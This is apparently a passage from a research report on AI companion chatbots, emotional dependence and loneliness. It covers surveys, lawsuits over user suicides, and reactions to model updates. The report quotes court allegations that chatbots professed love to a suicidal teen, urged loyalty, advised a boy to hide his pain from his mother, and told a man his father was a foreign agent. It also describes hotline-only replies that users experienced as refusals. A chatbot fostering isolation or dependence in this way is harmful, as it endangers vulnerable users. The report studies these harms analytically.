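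These studies also provide little evidence about affection and commands together. In the donated chats, romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of sessions, but the researchers sorted sessions by topic and did not count what the chatbots told people to do. A session of romantic role-play would be counted the same way whether the chatbot urged the user to ring a friend or to stay.

News coverage has treated these links as causal. In PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), one of the researchers, Diyi Yang, says that in many cases "people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A survey taken at one time cannot show that chatbots caused the loneliness, and the paper says that lower wellbeing could have led people to seek companionship from chatbots.

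### Do chatbots help people with little support?

Resource substitution theory predicts that people with the fewest friends gain most from a chatbot. Results from the Character.AI survey fit this prediction for intensive use in general. The link between intensive use and higher wellbeing was 0.25 for people with an average number of close friends and relatives, about 0.36 for those one standard deviation below average and 0.14 for those one standard deviation above. But the link between using chatbots for companionship and wellbeing was about the same regardless of how many close friends and relatives people had.

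Zhang and colleagues instead read this as a sign that heavy chatbot use may weaken the benefits of having friends. Both readings come from the same number. If intensive use and close friendships each matter less when a person has more of the other, the data cannot show whether chatbots make up for missing friends or make existing friends less valuable.

A study of older people in China gives the theory more support. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, of whom 168 used AI for company or comfort. The users had smaller social networks than non-users but were less lonely. Among people with relatively small networks, users scored 1.61 points lower than non-users on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, after adjustment for differences such as health and education.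 Among people with relatively large networks, they scored 0.67 points lower.

These people were also not a random sample, and their differences from non-users may make chatbots look better. Users were better educated and more confident with smartphones, and people who are comfortable with technology may find it easier to stay in touch with their families. The researchers adjusted for both differences, but could not adjust for how lonely people had been before they started using AI. People with large networks also had less loneliness to reduce, which could make the difference look smaller for them.

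*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third, but only if they had started with strong support from family and friends. Feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more anxiety about social situations later. Hu did not measure time with other people, so the students might have become more anxious without seeing their friends less. A stricter model, which compares each student with themselves over time, did not produce a usable result, so lasting differences between students could explain both findings.

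Age may account for some of this disagreement. A retired widow may have few chances to meet new people, while a student in a dormitory is surrounded by possible friends. An evening with a chatbot could let the student avoid the awkward practice that makes meeting people easier. The studies also differed in what they measured. Hu measured how supported students felt, while Chen and colleagues measured whether people used AI for company at all.

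The Guangzhou study is the most informative on emotional dependence. Chen and colleagues asked users whether they relied on AI to calm down, felt unsettled when it was unavailable, found it hard to stop using it and struggled to manage their emotions without it. These questions are close to this report's definition of emotional dependence, but the researchers wrote them for this study and have not fully tested them. Each additional point on the five-point dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, even among people who used AI equally often and had similar social networks. How often people used AI had no clear link with loneliness.

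People with smaller social networks were also more dependent, as power-dependence theory predicts. The survey cannot show whether having few confidants made people dependent or whether dependent people had let friendships lapse. Users could still be less lonely than non-users on average, even if the most dependent users were lonelier than other users.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots. They found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, but problematic use, a tendency to worry and the size of a person's social network did.

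### Friendships among young users

Surveys of young people show that most still have friends and turn to them first. The Express Tribune reports on an Ipsos BVA survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland in early 2026. Asked whom they found it easy to talk to about mental health and personal matters, 68% named friends, 61% parents, 51% a chatbot, 49% health professionals in general and 37% psychologists.

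These figures suggest that if chatbots replace anyone for this group, they may be more likely to replace professionals than friends. But many young people found psychologists hard to talk to long before chatbots existed, and some who start with a chatbot may find it easier to see a psychologist later. The survey's questions covered what people found easy but not whom they had stopped seeing.

Gallup found that around 93% of young people had a strong friendship in person. This suggests that few are completely isolated, but it is weak evidence against chatbots gradually replacing friends, because a girl who had five close friends and now has one would still be in the 93%.

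### Selection and displacement

The main alternative to displacement is *selection*, which means that people with less human contact are more likely to start using chatbots. Selection can produce the same pattern as displacement, even in a study that follows people over time. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on anyone's social life, and that 1,000 people each spend 12 hours a week with others. Over a year, 200 of them lose a close friend and drop to six hours. Of those 200, 40% start using a chatbot, compared with 10% of everyone else.

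| | Started using a chatbot | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a close friend | 80 people | 120 people |
| Lost nobody | 80 people | 720 people |
| Average weekly contact before | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Average weekly contact after | 9 hours | 11.1 hours |

Weekly contact with other people fell by three hours among the chatbot users and by less than one hour among the others. The two groups had equal contact at the start, so adjusting for starting contact would not explain the difference. The chatbot was harmless, but someone could tell this only if they knew about the lost friends.

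Several findings suggest selection, meaning that people who are already isolated or distressed turn to chatbots more. Lonelier people went on to use chatbots more on both of Folk and Dunn's measures, whereas chatbot use predicted loneliness on only one. In both the Character.AI and Guangzhou surveys, people who used AI for companionship had smaller social networks. Many of the people who shared most with a chatbot were in distress that may have begun long before they started using it.

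There is weaker evidence that a recent loss leads people to use chatbots. In Folk and Dunn's study, people felt less connected after a breakup but did not use chatbots more, and other major life events did not increase use either. In Guangzhou, bereavement in the past year was about as common among AI users (19%) as among non-users (17%). People may instead turn to chatbots because they have had few confidants for years or because their friendships have slowly faded, and a survey limited to major events would miss both.

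Selection also cannot explain the extra dinners alone in the French trial, because researchers assigned people at random. The two explanations are compatible, since a lonely man might turn to a chatbot because he has few friends and then see slightly less of them. The long-term studies are good evidence for the first step, but the evidence for the second comes more from the trials.

Chatbots could still be unsafe if people with little other support are simply more likely to use them. Instructions to stay with the chatbot and instructions to contact other people would then both reach many users who have few others to turn to.

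National trends cannot show whether chatbots affect people's contact with others. YouGov found that loneliness in Australia fell from 39% to 29% between September 2025 and May 2026, while people were using chatbots in increasingly personal ways, but the people who became less lonely may not have been the ones using chatbots. Research by Valeria Pfeifer, described by the Association for Psychological Science, found that the number of words people spoke each day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019. That decline came before ChatGPT, so part of any later fall in conversation could be a continuation of it.

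If selection is the main cause, a person's contact with others should fall before they start using a chatbot. If displacement is the main cause, it should fall afterwards. To tell which came first, researchers would need to ask about both contact and chatbot use every few weeks, starting before people adopt a chatbot. This would help more than larger surveys.

*The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* surveyed 1,923 older Dutch people four times between 2011 and 2022, each time counting how many people they were often in touch with. Those who used the internet socially were later slightly less lonely, but the researchers found no evidence that a change in the number of contacts explained this. The result does not carry over to chatbots, because social internet use puts people in touch with other people. But researchers could survey chatbot users in a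 similar way to see whether their circle of contacts shrinks, and ask whether the chatbot had told them to see other people or stay away from them.

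## Court cases and users' own accounts

Families suing over a death have quoted in court some of what chatbots told people to do, which the long-term surveys did not record. In three American cases, relatives allege that a chatbot acted as a lover or close friend to a young man or boy who later died by suicide, and that it gave him instructions or advice that put him in danger or cut him off from others. By early December 2026, no court was reported to have decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. Other users say that a warm, forceful reply kept them alive.

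A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, quotes messages from the chat and gives the family's account of how they affected the user. The messages are stronger evidence than the account because the company holds the full log and could expose a false quotation. But the family's lawyers pick the messages that help their client, and the company's lawyers do the same when they respond.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

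Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to a Character.AI chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in the series *Game of Thrones*. He died in February 2024, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* quotes the last exchange from her complaint. Sewell told the character he loved her and promised to come home to her. The chatbot said it loved him too and added, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." When he asked what would happen if he came home right now, it replied, "Please do, my sweet king."

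The first of these replies expresses attachment and directs Sewell towards the chatbot. Neither reply mentions death, and the chatbot may have been continuing a love story in which someone returns from a journey. But Sewell had talked about suicide with the same character, and a person who remembered those conversations would have had good reason to ask what he meant by "home".

The character had also asked Sewell to "stay loyal to me" and told him, "Don't entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women," according to International Business Times' *Teen Boy Killed Himself After Falling in Love with AI*. The theory of coercive control predicts this kind of rule, with love as the stated reason, although this one forbids girlfriends and not family or friends. In an earlier exchange published by The New York Times, the character told him that she wouldn't let him hurt himself or leave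 her, and that she would die if she lost him. There the chatbot used a claim of need to argue against suicide, so its affectionate commands could discourage self-harm as well as restrict his relationships.

Garcia also describes behaviour that fits emotional dependence. She alleges that her son became withdrawn within about two months of starting to use the app and gave up basketball. When his parents took away his phone, he looked for other devices he could use to reach the chatbot. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. Few participants in the trials and surveys reported anything so severe. It is unclear from his behaviour whether the affection, the commands or something else made the app hard to give up. A therapist who saw him five times in late 2023 diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder but did not know about the chatbot. As a result, nobody examined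 at the time whether his distress had led him to it or followed from it.

The public record of the conversations is incomplete. Character.AI lets users rewrite a chatbot's replies, and Garcia's lawyers acknowledge that some of the surviving messages are labeled "edited". Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read her son's final messages but she could not, because the company called them trade secrets (Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*).

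When Garcia sued, Character.AI declined to comment but announced new protections for users under 18 the same day. It later asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, but in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of it to continue. In January 2026 the company, its two founders and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and the families in four other cases, as Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. That period ended in April 2026, and unless someone revives the case, no jury will hear the evidence on what caused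 Sewell's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general-purpose tool rather than a companion. His parents sued in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). Of the three complaints, theirs is the most relevant to other sources of support, because they allege that ChatGPT came between Adam and his family.

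In one exchange they quote, Adam wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother. ChatGPT replied that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. In another, it told him it was wise for the time being not to open up to his mother about his pain. ChatGPT claims a special bond at the brother's expense in the first reply, and in the second it directs Adam away from the person perhaps best placed to help. As with the possessive companion that Chen and Hiniker describe, the affection and the directive come in separate replies.

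OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The company called his death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it. It also said Adam had told the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he started using it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)).

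Both sides' accounts of the messages could be accurate. Suppose a chatbot recommends a helpline in 100 replies and advises a boy in one reply not to tell his mother. By a count of directives, the chatbot sent him to other people 100 times out of 101. But he had already ignored the helpline number many times, and the reply about his mother might have come on the evening he was deciding whether to speak to her. Or he might never have intended to tell her, and the reply might have changed nothing. The count would be the same in either case.

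Adam's history weakens any claim that ChatGPT first gave him suicidal thoughts. But that history also made him vulnerable, so it doesn't show that the replies were harmless.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped Raine with similar lawsuits so that courts could handle their shared evidence and legal questions together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, and MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. The judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (1 December 2026) described families still trying to establish whether the company could be held legally responsible.

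### Gavalas v. Google and newer lawsuits

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died in October 2025, about two months after he started using Google's Gemini. His father, Joel Gavalas, sued in March 2026, alleging that Gemini drew his son into a series of delusions and sent him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami International Airport (O'Brien, 2026). According to the complaint, Jonathan had come to see Gemini as his wife, and Gemini had told him that his father was working for a foreign intelligence service. If so, the chatbot gave Jonathan a reason to distrust someone who might have noticed that he was ill.

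The father describes his son Jonathan as an "armed operative in an imagined war" and the last days as "coached suicide"; these phrases are his, not Gemini's. Google replied that Gemini had told Jonathan it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google also said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*).

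Reminding users that a chatbot is an AI may do little to weaken their attachment. The young woman whose Character.AI companion threatened to kill itself knew that it was not a person, but it still frightened her. In Jonathan's case, the affection may have mattered less than the delusions. Aquilina and colleagues found that some chatbots confirmed simulated users' false beliefs even without any romance. Jonathan's case is therefore weaker evidence about affectionate commands than Garcia's, where a single quoted reply contains both the love and the instruction.

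Google had filed no answer or motion by April 2026, and the first case management conference was due on 2 June, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* (2026). No ruling on the father's claims appears to have followed by early December.

EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes the allegations of a 13-year-old girl, whom the Center represents in a lawsuit filed on 4 November 2026. She came across Gemini through Google search on a school laptop and within a few months was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Her lawyers allege that it coached her to hide her distress and self-harm from her family. Their summary mentions no declarations of love, which suggests that, if the allegations are true, a chatbot can separate a child from her family's support without claiming to love her.

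On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states also cite ChatGPT's flattery and its imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company tried to make users dependent. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so the eight complaints provide little more evidence than one would.

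### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

The best-known account of a chatbot rescuing a user is an anonymous essay by a software engineer, a wife and mother, whose suicidal thoughts were so intense that she set an alarm every three minutes and tried to survive until the next one. When she decided to end her life, she showed ChatGPT her suicide note. It replied, "I am so, so glad you're still here to talk about this." It then told her it was "not letting this darkness lie to you anymore", and used what she had told it in earlier conversations to contradict each of the note's reasons for dying. Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in helping suicidal people, discusses the reply in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025).

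The reply was affectionate and forceful, but it only partly fits the definitions used here. The chatbot said it was glad she was alive, which is milder than claiming to love or need her. It told her what to believe about herself, but the published extracts contain no instruction to do anything. The most important feature of the reply may have been that it disagreed with her. When she described herself as a failure, the chatbot called that a lie instead of agreeing, as a flattering chatbot would have done.

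The essay also does not establish how ChatGPT affected her other sources of support. She confided only in ChatGPT. It may have reached someone whom no person could have reached, or its availability may have made it easier for her not to tell her family.

Freedenthal collects other accounts. One woman whose partner had died by suicide said ChatGPT was better than any hotline because she could say she was suicidal without anyone calling the police. Another told The Boston Globe that it had stopped her from killing herself several times, and asked, "How could I stop using it?" Her question may express gratitude, dependence or both. A man who commented on Freedenthal's article had turned to Gemini after his wife left him and his family called the police on him, but it would only give him a hotline number. He thought the hotline existed to absolve people of guilt. His comment is a reason for caution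 about the companies' defence that they referred users to hotlines many times, since a person may hear the referral as a refusal to talk.

Anecdotes can also be false. Freedenthal mentions a viral story about ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack, which turned out to be a hoax written by ChatGPT. But she has spoken to several people who say a chatbot helped them, and she believes them.

The most cited figure comes from *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika. About 3% (30 people) credited Replika with helping them when they were suicidal. The study's abstract refers to Replika halting suicidal thoughts, while Freedenthal writes that it stopped people from attempting suicide. Many people have suicidal thoughts without attempting suicide, so ending those thoughts does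 not necessarily prevent a death.

The 30 students brought up suicide without being asked about it, which makes it less likely that they were saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But 3% is a poor estimate of how often Replika helps, because other students may have had the same experience and not mentioned it. The survey of Replika users was also less likely to include students who had given it up because it made them feel worse, and it could not include anyone who had died.

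### Forum posts and interviews

Many users neither came close to death nor believe a chatbot saved them. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) analysed 582 posts about mental health written between 2017 and 2021 on a Reddit forum for Replika users. They found that some users had become emotionally dependent on Replika in a way that differs from other dependence on technology. These users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions and that they had to look after it.

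These posts fit De Freitas's later idea of caregiving-system capture. They also give some support to the prediction that needy pleas work better on users who are already attached, which the short experiments could not test.

Teenagers describe a similar struggle to stop. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025) examined 318 posts on a Character.AI forum by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had started using the app for support or creative play and then become strongly attached. They wrote about losing sleep, falling behind at school, straining their relationships with other people, and returning to the app after trying to quit. Those who quit often did so after recognising the harm or becoming more involved in life offline, and some left because the app became more restrictive. The study relied on what the teenagers chose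 to post, so it could not establish whether their relationships were already poor before they used the chatbot.

Interviews give a more favourable picture. For *My Chatbot Companion* (2021), Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had become friends with Replika. Participants generally found the relationship rewarding and thought it was good for their wellbeing, partly because they felt accepted and not judged. Their views of how it affected the rest of their social lives were more mixed. Some also felt that other people looked down on such relationships, which could make users less willing to talk to friends about an important part of their lives.

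The teenagers' posts and the interviews probably differ largely because of who took part. People who want to quit an app have a reason to post about it, and researchers who recruit people with a chatbot friend will mostly find people who like having one. Both could accurately describe different users of similar products.

### What would have happened otherwise

A single authentic message proves that a chatbot can tell a distressed boy it loves him and ask him to come home. Individual cases can also show how harm might come about, in more detail than a survey can. Sewell's search for another device, for example, illustrates an inability to stop. But a collection of such cases cannot show how often these replies occur, because it leaves out the conversations in which nothing went wrong.

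Nor can it show how many deaths chatbots cause or prevent. About 720,000 people worldwide died by suicide in 2023, or roughly 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, the number of deaths among them each year would be:

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000

That is almost 1,400 deaths a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. The true figure could be higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and health. Many of these people would have used the chatbot shortly before they died, and some would have told it how they felt. A troubling conversation followed by a death therefore does not by itself prove that the conversation caused the death.

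A real effect could easily go unnoticed. By the same arithmetic, if ChatGPT raised or lowered the suicide rate by 1%, there would be about 720 more or fewer deaths a year. By December 2025, Freedenthal had counted 11 suicides publicly linked to any chatbot since March 2023. That count is compatible with either effect, because most families may never read the chat logs, and someone who would have died without a chatbot's help can't be told apart from anyone else who is still alive.

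A person's messages before and after a reply can strengthen a causal claim. If Adam had written that he was about to tell his mother, and had dropped the plan after ChatGPT advised against it, this would be much better evidence than the advice alone. Companies hold the complete logs, so Garcia's complaint about trade secrets matters beyond her own case.

### The argument over company responsibility

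Garcia argues that companies should be held responsible for harm because they chose the features that caused it. In her testimony, she says that human-like mannerisms, constant validation, memory and possessiveness came between children and the people in their lives. In her view, Character.AI and Google could have included safeguards and crisis procedures but rushed to win customers. She compares chatbots to tobacco, unsafe toys and cars without seatbelts, which Congress regulated after companies put profit before safety.

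Many Character.AI users write the descriptions of characters that others talk to, which complicates the argument. A possessive character may get its personality from a stranger who invented it for fun. Garcia's lawyers respond that the company's model writes everything the character says after its opening line, and that the character's creator cannot see other users' conversations. On this view, only the company could notice a character pleading with a suicidal child.

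The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, opposes this kind of liability. He considers a chatbot's words to be speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects, and thinks that product liability law should apply only to physical goods. He also warns that if a supplier were liable for every app built on its model, it might stop letting other developers use the model. FIRE likewise argues in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades, and criticises Judge Conway's analysis of the issue as cursory.

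Her ruling decided less than supporters of either side sometimes suggest. She made no finding about how Sewell died, because at that stage a judge asks only whether the family would have a valid claim if the facts it alleges were true. She wrote that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage", but she allowed the company to argue that its users had a right to receive it. Emotional dependence makes that argument awkward, and even Goldman is uncomfortable defending a listener's right to hear something when the listener was allegedly addicted to it and harmed himself.

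Conway also ruled that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. An affectionate command involves both, since the words "Please come home to me" are an expression, but the decision to train characters to profess love, or to let them keep doing so after a child has mentioned suicide, is a matter of design. Goldman thinks the distinction is illusory because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. Garcia settled before the question was resolved, and the courts hearing the California cases against OpenAI may now have to address it.

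Causation is a separate obstacle. Freedenthal notes that about 10% of Americans who die by suicide saw a mental health professional in the previous week, and that these deaths alone do not show that the professional did anything wrong. She applies the same reasoning to chatbots but would still hold a company responsible for a reckless or negligent product. A court that took this approach would consider how much care the company had taken as well as the outcome. Advice to hide suicidal thoughts from a parent would be hard to defend by that standard, since trained helpers try to do the opposite. Warmth would be easier to defend, because some people credit it with their survival.

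Liability could also make companies too cautious. If a user died after a chatbot gave only a hotline number, the family would have a much weaker case than if the chatbot had replied affectionately, even if a warmer reply might have prevented the death. A company that wanted only to avoid lawsuits would therefore have its chatbot give the number and end the conversation. Freedenthal fears that people who have worked up the courage to say they want to die would feel rejected by this. She proposes that companies hire mental health professionals who could take over such conversations, so that users reach a person without having to start again.

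## What happened when companies and lawmakers changed chatbot behaviour

Companies have altered or closed many of the chatbots people were attached to, and users' reactions are a rough test of whether they had become dependent. Users expressed more distress on forums after such changes, but some of it faded within about two weeks. Grief alone doesn't show whether anyone had trouble living without a chatbot. OpenAI reports that its models now give far fewer replies that encourage unhealthy reliance, but it has not shown that users rely on them less. California and New York require crisis referrals and reminders that a chatbot is not human, but neither state's companion law prohibits a chatbot from declaring love or pleading with a user to stay.

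### Distress after an update

If affectionate replies make people dependent, taking the affection away should leave them distressed and struggling to cope. People who were only fond of the chatbot should also be upset at losing it, but they should recover over time, while dependent users would keep trying to get it back or replace it.

In *Chatbot attachment issues*, Boles (2026) describes a study by De Freitas and colleagues of 54,861 Reddit posts from the months before and after two chatbot updates. In the first, in February 2023, Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. Some adult subscribers took the change as a romantic rejection. In the second, in August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering.

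| Reddit posts | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative in the 30 days before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative in the 30 days after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing an attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

The share of negative posts rose by 25 percentage points among Replika users and 13 among ChatGPT users. Romance may explain the difference by having created stronger bonds, but the two updates also differed. Replika removed a feature that people had paid for and gave no warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 beforehand. De Freitas also acknowledges that people who post on Reddit may have fewer friends offline than other users, and that the wording of their posts is not a clinical assessment.

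Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, found 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company closed, restricted or altered a chatbot that people used for companionship. Safety or regulation was a reason for half of them. For the 19 cases with enough data, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software flagged signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of words linked to grief.

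The researchers then estimated how far each kind of distress departed from its earlier course. In simplified form, their model was:

distress on a given day = baseline + earlier trend + mood on unrelated forums + jump at the change + (new daily trend × days since the change)

The unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, helped to account for events that affected everyone. After a typical change, the odds that a post showed anxiety rose by 10%, stress by 6% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%. If 20 in every 1,000 posts had shown suicidal thoughts before, about 22 would afterwards. The plausible range for the change in the odds of suicidal thoughts runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise.

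Stress jumped by 0.056 on the model's scale, then fell by 0.0038 a day relative to its earlier trend, so the increase would disappear after about 15 days (0.056 ÷ 0.0038). This looks more like a shock than a lasting inability to cope, but forum posts cannot show whether people had recovered, left the forum or moved to another chatbot.

Some changes removed a way of keeping up the relationship, such as romantic role-play or access to a particular model. Compared with other changes, these raised the odds of suicidal language by a further 46% and of loneliness by 35%. This suggests that people were upset about more than inconvenience, although the words they used about grief were unexpectedly more positive after these changes.

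Do and colleagues measured what people wrote, so a change in who was posting could look like a change in how people felt. If 20 of a forum's 1,000 daily posts came from people who write about suicide, and an update made those people post 11.5% more often without feeling any worse, that would produce the whole estimated increase. The software also relied on short sequences of words, and might have misclassified an angry post about a company "killing" a chatbot as a sign of danger. Except where people lost access completely, the researchers included only changes that provoked a documented backlash, so they left out changes that users accepted calmly.

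### Grief and dependence

People can grieve for a spouse, a dog or a job without having been unhealthily dependent on them. *Unregulated emotional risks of AI wellness apps* (De Freitas and Cohen, 2025) lists dysfunctional dependence as a separate risk from *ambiguous loss*, which is grief for someone who is neither clearly present nor clearly gone. The second term fits a companion that keeps its name and face after an update but talks very differently. De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se" and can make people more resilient, but he worries that it leaves them open to harm from a company's decisions.

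*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a married father who played a prince protected by a female knight in an AI chat app. He thought about that world constantly and decided to uninstall the app. "Now I feel empty," he wrote. His preoccupation suggests that he was becoming dependent, but he managed to stop, which a dependent person finds hard. His sadness afterwards is weaker evidence about dependence than his preoccupation or his ability to stop.

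In the Reddit posts that Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied, people who had ended the relationship themselves showed a greater sense of closure. Those who thought a change was reversible often got stuck repeatedly trying to fix their companion. Such attempts are better evidence of dependence than grief is, because they show that the person has trouble letting go. They don't prove dependence, though, since someone might try just as hard to recover lost family photographs.

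A systematic review by Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026), *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, covers 14 studies of dependence on companion chatbots and of what happens when those chatbots are changed or lost. Users described crying, insomnia and panic, and some described a shutdown as murder. The reports of anxiety and withdrawal came largely from what people wrote online, not from clinical diagnoses. The reviewers conclude that the evidence shows associations but cannot establish what caused the distress. They searched only for free-to-read papers, and half of the 14 studies were qualitative.

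After losing a companion, some people tried to recreate it on another service by copying over their old conversations. Others deleted the app or limited their time on it. A few studies suggest the loss led people to put more time into human relationships, which would fit the trial in which people who gave up AI for two weeks saw more of others. The review doesn't include how many people responded in each way, so it is unclear from the review whether removing a companion usually restores other support.

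Companies could find out fairly easily how a change to a chatbot affects its users. They often release updates to some users before others. They could choose the first group at random and, a month later, ask both groups how they had been sleeping, whom they had seen and whether they had started using a different chatbot.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is the best-documented loss of a general-purpose chatbot. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, OpenAI launched the model in May 2024 and first removed it in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI soon restored it after protests. In late September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system might switch models partway through an emotional conversation, whatever model the user had chosen. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the second time on 13 February 2026, with about two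 weeks' notice. Wu counted 61,846 original posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026.

Much of the early protest was not about attachment. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical purposes, and some did both. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are weak evidence about ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

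Many people objected to losing the choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Reactance theory predicts this anger when a company takes away an option, even from people who could manage without it. In one post, a user complained that GPT-5 ignored users' emotions and was "even daring to make demands". This is a single post, but it fits the idea that people resent instructions more from a chatbot that seems not to care.

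Protesters called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which tested the complaint and concluded that empathy had not changed. If the newer models were just as empathetic, users may have been missing a familiar manner, or GPT-4o's readiness to agree with them. GPT-4o's replacement resembles the test that Lakhan proposed for telling whether people are attached to one companion or simply lack other sources of comfort. GPT-5 was available in the same app, but the most attached users did not find it an acceptable replacement.

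### What companies changed

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on an attempt to reduce emotional reliance. In October 2025 it made explicit in its instructions that ChatGPT should "support and respect users' real-world relationships". It trained GPT-5, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, to encourage users who seemed too attached to contact other people. It then measured how often replies fell short of its guidelines on emotional reliance.

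| How OpenAI measured replies | Compared with | Fall in unsatisfactory replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | About 80% |
| Ratings by clinicians on difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 42% |
| Automated scoring of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | Previous GPT-5 | 94% (from 50% of replies to 3%) |

The clinicians found the smallest improvement, but they compared GPT-5 with a different model. They disagreed with each other about roughly a quarter of the replies. OpenAI did not publish separate results for declarations of affection, pleas to stay or advice to avoid other people, so it is unclear which of these became rarer.

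The figures also don't show whether users benefited. OpenAI estimated how many users were strongly attached but gave no earlier figure for comparison. A chatbot could recommend calling a friend in every reply while the user kept talking only to the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues found people doing this with Claude.

About two weeks later, OpenAI made ChatGPT friendlier. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) warned that the warmer manner could be dangerous for isolated or vulnerable users. The two updates may have had opposite effects on attachment, since participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were most attached to a moderately warm chatbot.

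On commands, OpenAI said in 2025 that it wanted ChatGPT to help people with personal challenges by "guiding—not deciding". It developed this idea in October 2026 in a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces this version, which makes human agency one of five central values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this as strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves".

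A model that followed this principle would be less likely to tell a woman "you must leave" her husband after hearing about one bad evening. It might ask what she wanted and whom she could talk to. The principle is harder to apply when someone wants the chatbot to decide for them, as when Claude users asked whether to shower or eat first. OpenAI describes faithfulness to what people intend as the foundation of the Spec, but in such cases the user's request conflicts with their long-term independence. The Spec is too new for there to be evidence of its effect on users. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it.

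Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may provide it while helping the person find other sources of support. This allows warmth and discourages relying on Claude alone, but Claude must judge when suggesting other support would help and when it would feel like a brush-off.

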